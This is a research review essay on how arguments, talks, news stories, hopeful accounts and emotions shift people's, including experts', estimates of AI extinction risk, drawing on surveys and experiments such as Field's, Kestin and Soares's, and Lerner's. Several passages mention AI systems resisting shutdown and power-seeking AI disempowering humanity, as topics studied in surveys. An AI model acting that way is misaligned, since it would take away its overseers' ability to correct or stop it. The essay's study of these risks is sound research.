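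In other fields, too, scholars who collaborate with their opponents don't often change their minds completely. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies to test their competing predictions, which nobody can do for extinction by 2100.

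### Resisting an argument and resisting a wording

An expert whose estimate holds steady through months of argument may still be sensitive to wording. Participants in the adversarial collaboration answered the same question in the same format at the start and at the end. Someone who wrote 3% both times could have written "1 in 5,000" both times on a different form. Her answers would be equally stable, so their stability doesn't show which number better expressed her belief.

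An ESPAI respondent usually has no earlier answer to remember and little time to think, whereas participants in the adversarial collaboration knew their earlier answers and had spent weeks giving reasons for them. Their first estimates may even have anchored their last ones, in which case part of the stability would be due to bias.

It is usually a good sign when a forecaster's estimate stays the same after a change of wording, but ignoring an argument is reasonable only if the argument is weak or already familiar. The skeptics who stayed near 0.1% may have been right to be unimpressed, or they may have been too stubborn.

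Long deliberation may well make people less sensitive to wording by giving them a settled view. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning participants one of two versions of the main question, both before and after the debate. If the gap between versions shrank, the debate would have made estimates more stable, even if specialists and superforecasters still disagreed.

### Familiarity with AI safety

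*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) might seem to show that exposure to the arguments matters more than these projects suggest. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, about their knowledge of AI safety and their opinions on the risks. Many knew little about AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

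Experts more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was weakly and negatively correlated (−.23) with the belief that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

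Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the correlation can't show that learning about AI safety changed anyone's mind. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject and make a career of it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship program in which Field did the research. Their average agreement with the claim that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. A small group that is both very knowledgeable and very worried could produce much of the −.23 correlation even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else.

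The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. This doesn't establish that learning more about machine learning would reduce their concern, or that learning about safety concepts would increase it. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

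Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to the question. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four texts to read. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

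The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people got past the reading to the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text if evenly divided. Opinions on whether the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, so comparing the final answers of two groups that size would leave a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Comparing each person's change would be more precise but might still miss a modest effect. Field also measured agreement with statements, and an expert could change her probability of catastrophe without changing how much she agreed.

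The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point, even though it included only 11 skeptics. They learned the concepts that Field asked about and could explain some of them, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. People with less firmly held views might react differently.

### Which side was right to stay put

Some of the XPT's short-range questions now have answers, so the two sides' accuracy can be compared. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance.

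Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% among superforecasters. Both groups had expected slower AI progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

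This record doesn't show who was right about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't settle the dispute by adopting the better forecasters' view. Rapid progress counts somewhat against the skeptics' median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans. It is weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would destroy humanity, because both sides already expected very capable AI by 2100 and disagreed about what would follow.

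More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

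## Lectures, written arguments and risk narratives

Few experts will spend 80 hours on the case for AI risk, as the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration did. They are more likely to hear a talk, read an essay or see headlines before filling in a survey. Several research teams have measured how such brief exposure affects people's estimates, mostly among members of the public.

### A lecture at Harvard

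On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, spent the next 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, such as whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

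Kestin and Soares asked listeners before and after the event how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. They took the wording from ESPAI's AI-advances question, but told listeners to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The width of the ranges exaggerates this change. If we count each answer as the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

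The size of the shift depended on how much people had already heard or read about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

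We would expect roughly this pattern if people were learning from the talk. Familiarity didn't correlate significantly with people's estimates beforehand, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to rise. If they started near 50%, a rise of 12 points multiplied their odds by about 1.6. An AI researcher who started at ESPAI's median of 5% and gave the talk the same weight would end at about 8%.

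Other explanations also fit. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just heard an impressive talk may have decided in hindsight that they had known little. Newcomers may also have been more willing to give the answer they thought the speaker wanted. A comparison group could have helped, for instance one that heard an equally good speaker argue that AI will turn out well.

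People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. But a rousing speech with no new information could also raise both estimates and confidence.

The audience was also unusual, because people had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and their average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk didn't impress them, the matched answers overstate its effect.

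Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so he had a stake in the outcome. A replication by people with no such stake would be more convincing. To its credit, the paper prominently reports the result least helpful to his case, the average fall among the self-described experts.

That fall came from only two people, who each moved down by about one range. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate the counterarguments Kestin raised. But "expert level" described how much someone had heard about the arguments, not whether they had worked on AI. Ten people are also too few to rule out upward shifts. If a quarter of such experts tended to raise their estimates after a talk like this, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

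An evenly matched debate seems to have changed fewer minds. In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued at one of Canada's Munk Debates that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the opening vote as 67% for the motion and 33% against. According to The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023), only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions by the end. The comparison with Harvard is loose because a yes-or-no vote doesn't record a person's move from 60% to 80%.

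### Single arguments and their counterarguments

A talk combines many arguments with a speaker's charm and reputation. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an attempt to test arguments one at a time. Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 members of the American public over four rounds. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says that nobody checked it carefully for errors.

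In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The arguments for AI risk raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. The slight excess of increases over decreases could be due to chance. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as the observed 100 to 75 would occur about one time in fifteen.

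One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked ninth at raising estimates, though third for how compelling it seemed to readers. These rankings are rough, with about 45 people per argument. But if a decoy does about as well as some of the real arguments, part of the change in estimates in studies like this probably comes from telling people that they are about to read a reason to worry, or from asking them the same question twice.

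Counterarguments made a much bigger difference. AI Impacts' list of the arguments includes a few short replies to each. The "catastrophic tools" argument, for example, is that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. The replies are that developing such a technology doesn't make its use highly likely, and that technologies dangerous enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon. When participants saw replies like these below the argument, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance would produce such an uneven split only about one time in eighty. In the rounds without replies, estimates rose overall.

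It is reasonable to lower an estimate after seeing a good counterargument for the first time, but it is less clear that these counterarguments were good. One commenter on the list found them consistently bad, and participants who lowered their estimates often said that the original argument was fairly compelling. They may have reacted to the mere existence of a reply, or to whatever they had read last. Another commenter suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which would be a useful test. If estimates rose again, what participants read last would seem to matter more than the strength of the case.

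The least effective argument was the one from expert opinion, in which participants read that typical experts and forecasters often put the risk at around 0.4% to 5%. The median of participants' own estimates was 11% and the average was 24%, and a commenter suggested that the experts' lower figures led participants to lower theirs. This could be anchoring or a sensible decision to defer to people who know more. Either way, a figure that campaigners quote to alarm the public may reassure people whose own estimates were higher.

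The answer format also mattered. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Those who used sliders changed their estimates far more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. Some apparent changes of mind in before-and-after studies may therefore be due to imprecise slider placement.

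### News stories and headlines

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, found much larger shifts than AI Impacts did. In Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, 500 people each read an article or watched a video about the dangers of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a bigger effect than articles.

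In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. Average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise after Yudkowsky's Time article calling for AI development to be shut down. For some items, the median rose less than the average, so large increases by a few people may explain much of the change in those averages.

Neither study had a comparison group, and participants could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI, read or watched one item on the subject, and immediately estimated the risk again. The average estimate rose by about 8 points after a Fox News video about the White House responding to concerns over AI, and by as much after an Economist piece on how to stop AI going rogue. This suggests that the topic and the repeated question may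 have mattered more than the quality of the argument.

The Harvard audience's estimates rose by 6.4 percentage points, and those of the Observatory's first participants rose by 6.8. But the Observatory's participants started much lower, so their odds rose by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.3 at Harvard. For a single argument in the AI Impacts poll, the factor was about 1.1.

Randomized experiments better isolate the effect of risk narratives. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had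 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

The clearest effect was on the capability rating, which measured how likely participants thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. The existential headlines raised this rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

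Judging what AI is capable of is quite different from forecasting what it will do. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that their question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so they added a separate question about how likely each outcome was within ten years, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. This measure matters most here, but the article's main text doesn't give the effect of the existential headlines on the perceived likelihood of existential risks. It gives only their effect on the perceived likelihood of immediate harms, a rise of 0.36 in the second experiment and 0.07 in the third, neither significant after correction. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the missing result.

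The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk even led people to see AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. That could mean an alarming story makes people more uneasy about AI in general, but the evidence for this weakened in the third experiment.

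An alarmingly early date seems to have little effect on people's views. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment, but the earlier dates generally had no more effect than the later ones. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates also didn't meaningfully change when people expected the losses to occur. The forecasts were up to 34 years apart, so this is good evidence that people don't automatically adopt a date they have just read.

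Estimates are also poor predictors of what people will do. In message tests with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk mobilized people less than any other theme, including jobs and children. People can accept that extinction is possible and still find it too remote to act on.

### Hopeful accounts

There is very little evidence on hopeful accounts of AI. Hoes and Gilardi have the best test in principle, because one of their randomly assigned groups read only headlines about AI's benefits. But the text of their article gives no estimate of how those headlines changed anyone's view of the risks or the benefits. Five headlines about useful technology also fall far short of a utopian vision of the future.

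Another experiment, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, compared tones by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one took a more optimistic view, and the third mixed the two. All three raised perceived risk compared with the control group, and the fearful one raised it most. The hopeful one increased support for regulation most, partly by making people think regulation would work.

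So the hopeful article still made readers more worried than if they had read nothing, which isn't surprising, since it was a warning with an encouraging tone. Its smaller effect on perceived risk may not be a bias, because a reader who learns that a danger has plausible remedies has reason to think disaster less likely than a reader who learns only about the danger does.

A study of climate change suggests that describing a good future can make it seem less likely. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomized test in which some participants read personalized messages contrasting a future in which society acts on climate change with one in which it doesn't. Compared with a control group, they felt better about the good future and worse about the bad one, but rated the good future as less likely. Their estimates for the bad future didn't change significantly. The researchers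 had not planned this analysis in advance. The messages also described both futures together, so a purely hopeful message might have a different effect.

An alarming account might also make some good outcomes seem more likely, perhaps because people expect governments to respond to danger. In a pilot experiment with 42 people, about half first imagined being a US president whose advisers recommend a military strike in response to a Chinese breakthrough in AI. They gave probabilities five to nine percentage points higher than the rest did for four kinds of US-Chinese cooperation on AI, but the sample is too small to establish much.

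For AI, there is a further reason why a hopeful account might not lower estimates of risk. Stories in which AI cures every disease usually take for granted that AI will become extremely powerful. If we set aside the danger from weaker systems, the risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if powerful AI)

Suppose a reader thinks powerful AI is 50% likely to arrive and, if it does, 20% likely to end in catastrophe, for a total risk of 10%. A persuasive utopian essay might move those estimates to 70% and 15%. Her total risk would then rise slightly, to 10.5%, even though she had become more optimistic about what powerful AI would do. A researcher who asked only for the overall risk would conclude that the essay had hardly affected her.

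The best evidence that reassuring material lowers estimates of AI risk is the effect of the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll. But the counterarguments gave reasons to doubt a danger and did not describe a better future.

### The missing trial with experts

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned AI researchers or forecasters to read an alarming or utopian account of AI and then asked them for probabilities. In the closest study, Field compared three warnings with a neutral article and found no significant change. But none of the texts was hopeful, and the participants didn't give probabilities.

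The experts' comments suggest one reason vivid warnings might have little effect on them. One respondent dismissed the reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future from trends on a graph. The experts found Stuart Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field thinks the lack of change reflects firmly held worldviews and perhaps some defensiveness. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to tell whether views held firm or changed modestly.

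*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, a pilot survey of 28 machine-learning researchers by Vael Gates and a colleague, found similar tastes. The researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field, and some disliked an emphasis on fears. The survey didn't measure whether the readings changed anyone's beliefs, and researchers may like a text without being persuaded by it. One commenter noted that the most popular item, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, barely discusses AI risk until the last post.

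Long conversations may change views more than short readings do. In early 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and asked for their reactions to the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some changed their forecasts as they talked. Of the 30 who said at some point that artificial general intelligence would never arrive, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. In the four of these conversations that the analysts checked, the estimate came after the denial.

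This is the best evidence that hearing the case for AI risk can affect AI researchers, but it is hard to say how much. The interviewees judged the effect on themselves, there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could mean anything from a new estimate to a new interest in the subject. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment before, so many were probably hearing the arguments for the first time. They could also raise objections during a long conversation, whereas Field's participants read an excerpt that took less than five minutes.

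For forecasters, the nearest equivalent is a project in which superforecasters reviewed a long report by Joe Carlsmith on the risk that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, they put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, compared with 5% in his original report. He gives no estimates from before they read the report, so it is unclear whether reading it raised or lowered their estimates. The superforecasters' median in the XPT can't serve as a baseline, because the XPT question didn't cover disempowerment and the two groups of superforecasters may have differed.

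The reviewers' answers also depended on how they made their estimates. Carlsmith breaks the risk into six steps, all of which must happen for a catastrophe to occur. Multiplying the superforecasters' median probabilities for the six steps gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. Part of this difference may arise because a product of medians needn't equal the median of the products.

Carlsmith's reaction is a small example of an expert responding to a reassuring opinion. He lowered his estimate only somewhat, partly because the reviewers' arguments didn't persuade him and partly because he had already accounted for many thoughtful people seeing less risk than he does. The second reason is sound as far as it goes, since lowering his estimate again for the same doubts would count them twice. He also recognized that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more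 confident, so he had to give their lower ones some weight.

A direct trial would be practical. Organizers could randomly assign AI researchers to read a warning, a utopian essay or a neutral article of the same length, then ask them to estimate the probabilities of powerful AI, catastrophe and flourishing, and ask again a month later. Judging by the spread of answers to ESPAI's AI-advances question, they would need about 400 people per group, or about 1,200 in total, for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in average risk estimates. ESPAI recruited more than twice that total in 2023. Its data could already give a first estimate of the effect of Russell's argument, but the survey included no hopeful text for comparison.

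## Emotion and the judgment of risk

A warning about AI could raise a researcher's estimate of the probability of extinction by giving her new information or by frightening her. Trials of such warnings can't easily separate these effects, because a text that frightens readers usually also gives them reasons to worry. Outside AI, psychologists have come closer to separating them by changing people's feelings with material that contains little or no information about the risk they are judging.

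### How a feeling could stand in for evidence

By Bayes' rule, a feeling should change an estimate only if the feeling is more likely when the danger is real. An experienced nurse who feels uneasy about a patient may have noticed signs she can't yet name, so her unease is evidence that something is wrong. But if a sad film leaves her gloomy, her gloom shouldn't change her estimate of the chance of a flood, because the film would have had the same effect whether or not a flood was coming.

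The review *Affect Risk and Decision Making* explains why people might use the affect heuristic to judge a probability. Consulting their feelings is easier than weighing reasons or recalling relevant cases, especially when they have little attention to spare or the judgment is complex, as it is for a survey question about human extinction.

People may treat an emotion itself as information about risk, or frightened people may recall frightening examples more easily and conclude that such events are common. The four studies in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* favor the first explanation. In those studies, strong emotion didn't always distort judgments of likelihood. If people use a mood as information, they should be able to discount it once they notice that it came from something unrelated to the risk.

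### News stories and unrelated causes of death

Tversky and Johnson (1981) gave an early report of the classic experiments on this question in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, and published the full results in 1983. Participants read short newspaper-style stories, including a distressing account of one person's death. They then estimated how many people die each year from a range of causes.

The two psychologists varied the cause of death in the story. They expected a story about a death from leukemia, for example, to raise estimates most for leukemia, somewhat less for similar diseases, and hardly at all for unrelated dangers. Instead, estimates rose for all the dangers, and the size of the increase did not depend on how similar a danger was to the cause of death in the story.

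This effect is hard to explain as learning. One leukemia death is almost no evidence of how many people die of leukemia nationally, and no evidence of how many die in fires. If the story had worked by reminding readers of other deaths, it should have reminded them of similar deaths more than dissimilar ones. But a bad mood could easily raise every estimate at once.

A story about a happy event had an opposite effect of comparable size, lowering estimates for all the risks. Among the classic experiments, this is the closest parallel to a utopian account of AI. It suggests that a hopeful essay could lower a reader's estimate of danger by improving the reader's mood, even if it gave no reason to think the danger was smaller. But the happy story had nothing to do with the dangers people were judging, whereas a utopian essay makes claims about AI itself.

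### When good news about benefits lowers the risk

People who think a technology is useful also tend to think it is safe. For example, people see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and cigarettes and food additives as the reverse. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) points out that in the real world risk and benefit are more likely to rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. The paper proposes that people base both judgments on a single good or bad impression. If so, information about only the risks or only the benefits should change people's judgment of the other.

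To test this, they asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a paragraph about each technology and rated the technologies again. They randomly assigned each student paragraphs arguing that the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high, or the benefits were low.

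The low-risk paragraph on nuclear power mentioned the industry's safety record and the federal regulators stationed at every plant, but not its benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students' ratings were much less consistent than the average ratings. The paragraphs moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the wrong way 23% of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all attempts.

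Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the same paragraphs and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in the rating that each paragraph did not address.

| Paragraphs argued that | Predicted effect | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Judged benefit falls | −1.01 |
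| Risks are low | Judged benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Judged risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Judged risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up, but the last did not. Reading that a technology has few benefits didn't make people think it was more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that bad news about benefits may not provoke much emotion, or that people know that useless technologies are rarely very risky.

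The study had no group that read nothing, so it can't rule out that people tend to give somewhat lower risk ratings the second time they are asked. That tendency would explain part of the drop after good news about benefits, and it may have hidden a small rise after bad news. Comparing the two groups removes this problem. People who read that benefits were high lowered their risk ratings by about half a point more than people who read that benefits were low.

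So praise for a technology can make it seem safer, but it is less clear that feelings are responsible. Neither experiment measured how the paragraphs made people feel. Efendic and colleagues warn that explanations that don't involve emotion also fit the results. People may use "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. A student asked how beneficial nuclear power is to society may also subtract the harm it does. If so, learning that it is safer than she thought is a good reason to give a higher answer.

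A second experiment by Finucane and colleagues makes the emotional explanation somewhat more plausible. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate 23 technologies and activities, either without a time limit or with about five seconds for each. For a typical item, the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −.12 among students without a time limit and −.37 among those with one. The theory predicts a stronger negative correlation under time pressure, because people who have no time to reason must rely more on impressions. But when the correlation was calculated within each student's ratings, the difference between the groups was smaller (−.33 against −.45) and only borderline significant.

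### Fear and anger

Jennifer Lerner and colleagues showed in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) that estimates of risk don't simply rise with bad feelings and fall with good ones. They studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some participants saw media reports chosen to frighten them, such as one about bioterrorism. Others saw reports chosen to make them angry, such as one showing people celebrating the attacks.

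Fear raised people's estimates of risk and the number of precautions they planned, while anger lowered both. The feelings people had before the experiment showed the same pattern. Both groups greatly overestimated the danger, so the angry group's estimates were closer to the truth but still too high.

A report on bioterrorism informs people about terrorism as well as frightening them, so some of the effect attributed to fear might have come from learning. The effect of anger is harder to explain this way. Footage of people celebrating an attack is, if anything, a sign that more attacks are likely, yet the people who saw it gave lower risk estimates than the people who were frightened.

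The usual explanation is that each emotion comes with a way of seeing the situation, which people carry into their next judgment. Fear involves a sense that things are uncertain and out of one's control, so a frightened person goes on to expect harm. An angry person feels certain and in control, and so expects to cope.

A year later, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues tried to induce the two emotions again in some of the same people (*Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, 2005). Fear again raised risk estimates and anger lowered them, even when people were recalling the risks of the past year and already knew what had happened.

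*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) compared people who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center with people who lived farther away. Distance was related to their estimates of terror risks but not of everyday risks such as violent crime, whereas the gloom from Tversky and Johnson's stories raised estimates of unrelated risks too. Emotion may explain the link between distance and terror estimates, but people near a city that terrorists had just attacked also had some reason to think they were in more danger than people in rural Montana.

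The evidence is less settled for anger than for fear. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* found that sadness made sad events seem more likely and anger made angering events seem more likely. Terrorist attacks are infuriating, so anger should have raised estimates of terrorism, but it lowered them.

A recent replication of related work also gave a mixed result. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) asked 780 Americans about their usual emotions. Participants also judged their chances of experiencing 23 events, from winning an award to developing cancer, compared with other people of the same age and gender. After controlling for the other emotions, the researchers found that fearful people were more pessimistic overall and angry people more optimistic, as Lerner's theory predicts. For bad events alone, however,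 both fear and anger were associated with pessimism.

Even the overall result for anger depends on the statistical adjustment. Before the adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic (a correlation of −.15), because they also tended to be more fearful and less happy. Lu and colleagues measured lasting personality traits and did not try to make anyone angry, so their study can't overturn an experiment that did. They also asked people to compare themselves with their peers, so their results don't transfer easily to human extinction, a risk everyone shares.

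The same study has one of the few results on hope. Hopeful people were more optimistic about events whose outcome is ambiguous. The theory had predicted that they would be less optimistic, because hope, like fear, involves uncertainty and limited control. But their optimism was mostly about good events. Once the researchers accounted for fear, anger and happiness, more hopeful people did not think bad events any less likely.

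These findings make "alarming" too broad a label for accounts of AI. A warning about machines that nobody understands or can switch off would mainly frighten readers, while one about executives risking everyone's lives for profit would mainly make them angry. If Lerner's results apply here, the second warning could raise estimates of catastrophe less than the first, or even lower them. If Lu's results for bad events apply, both might raise them. An experiment that used a single alarming article, or averaged over several, could miss this difference.

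### What toxicologists feel about chemicals

Most of these participants were students or members of the public judging things they knew little about. The best-known evidence on experts comes from toxicologists, whose job is to judge how dangerous chemicals are.

*Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) surveyed toxicologists and the public in Canada. The public viewed chemicals quite negatively and paid little attention to dose size. They generally doubted that animal studies can predict harm to humans, yet had great confidence in animal studies that found evidence of cancer. Many toxicologists did not consider even those studies highly predictive.

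The toxicologists still disagreed with one another. Their technical judgments varied with where they worked, their sex, and their general worldview, none of which should matter if everyone reads the same evidence in the same way.

Emotion could explain some of this variation. Among the Americans surveyed after the 2001 attacks, men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of the gap. The same might be true of men and women in toxicology, but the Canadian results can't establish it. Toxicologists in industry and in universities may differ because they have seen different data, or because people with different views of the world choose different employers.

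*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) analyzed 312 questionnaires from members of the British Toxicology Society, who generally judged the risks of chemicals to be quite low. In a follow-up, Slovic's team looked at feelings more directly by asking 97 of the society's toxicologists to quickly rate how good or bad 30 chemicals seemed, including benzene, aspirin and dioxin in food. The toxicologists then judged the risk from an exposure to each chemical of less than a hundredth of the level that would start to concern a regulator.

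Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 saw more risk in the chemicals they had rated as worse, with a median correlation of −.50 between how good a chemical seemed and how risky they judged it. The researchers argued that at such low doses every chemical should look about equally harmless, and feelings about it should make no difference.

This shows that feelings and risk judgments are correlated even among specialists, but not that the feelings came first. A toxicologist may dislike benzene because she has spent years reading about what it does to bone marrow. The tiny dose was supposed to make that knowledge irrelevant, but many scientists think some carcinogens have no completely safe dose. They can consistently see more risk in a trace of benzene than in a trace of aspirin. The order of the questions may also have added to the correlation, since a person who has just called a chemical bad may not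 want to call it safe.

AI researchers who dread advanced AI probably give higher probabilities of extinction, but their estimates may cause the dread. To find out, someone would have to change the feelings of randomly chosen experts and see whether their estimates changed too.

In 2015, Alain Cohn and colleagues had financial professionals think about either a stock market crash or a boom. Those who thought about a crash then took fewer risks, apparently because they were more fearful. Emotion can therefore affect what experienced people do in their own field. But the professionals were choosing how much risk to take, and fear can make investors more cautious without changing their estimates of the odds.

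### From a mood to a chance of extinction

These results apply to an AI researcher answering a survey only if an alarming account changes how she feels. It might not, since some of the experts who read warnings in Field's experiment dismissed them as drama. Readers may also respond to vivid detail in ways that don't depend on emotion.

The feeling would also have to last until the researcher answers a survey. In the experiments, people gave their estimates soon after the story or report, but a researcher may have read an alarming essay weeks before the survey arrives. The effect could last that long under Lerner's theory, in which an emotion affects judgment until the problem that caused it goes away, so a researcher who is frightened by the prospect of advanced AI may stay frightened for years.

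She would also have to not already have a settled answer, which is probably true of many ESPAI respondents. The skeptics who spent 80 hours on the subject could remember what they had concluded.

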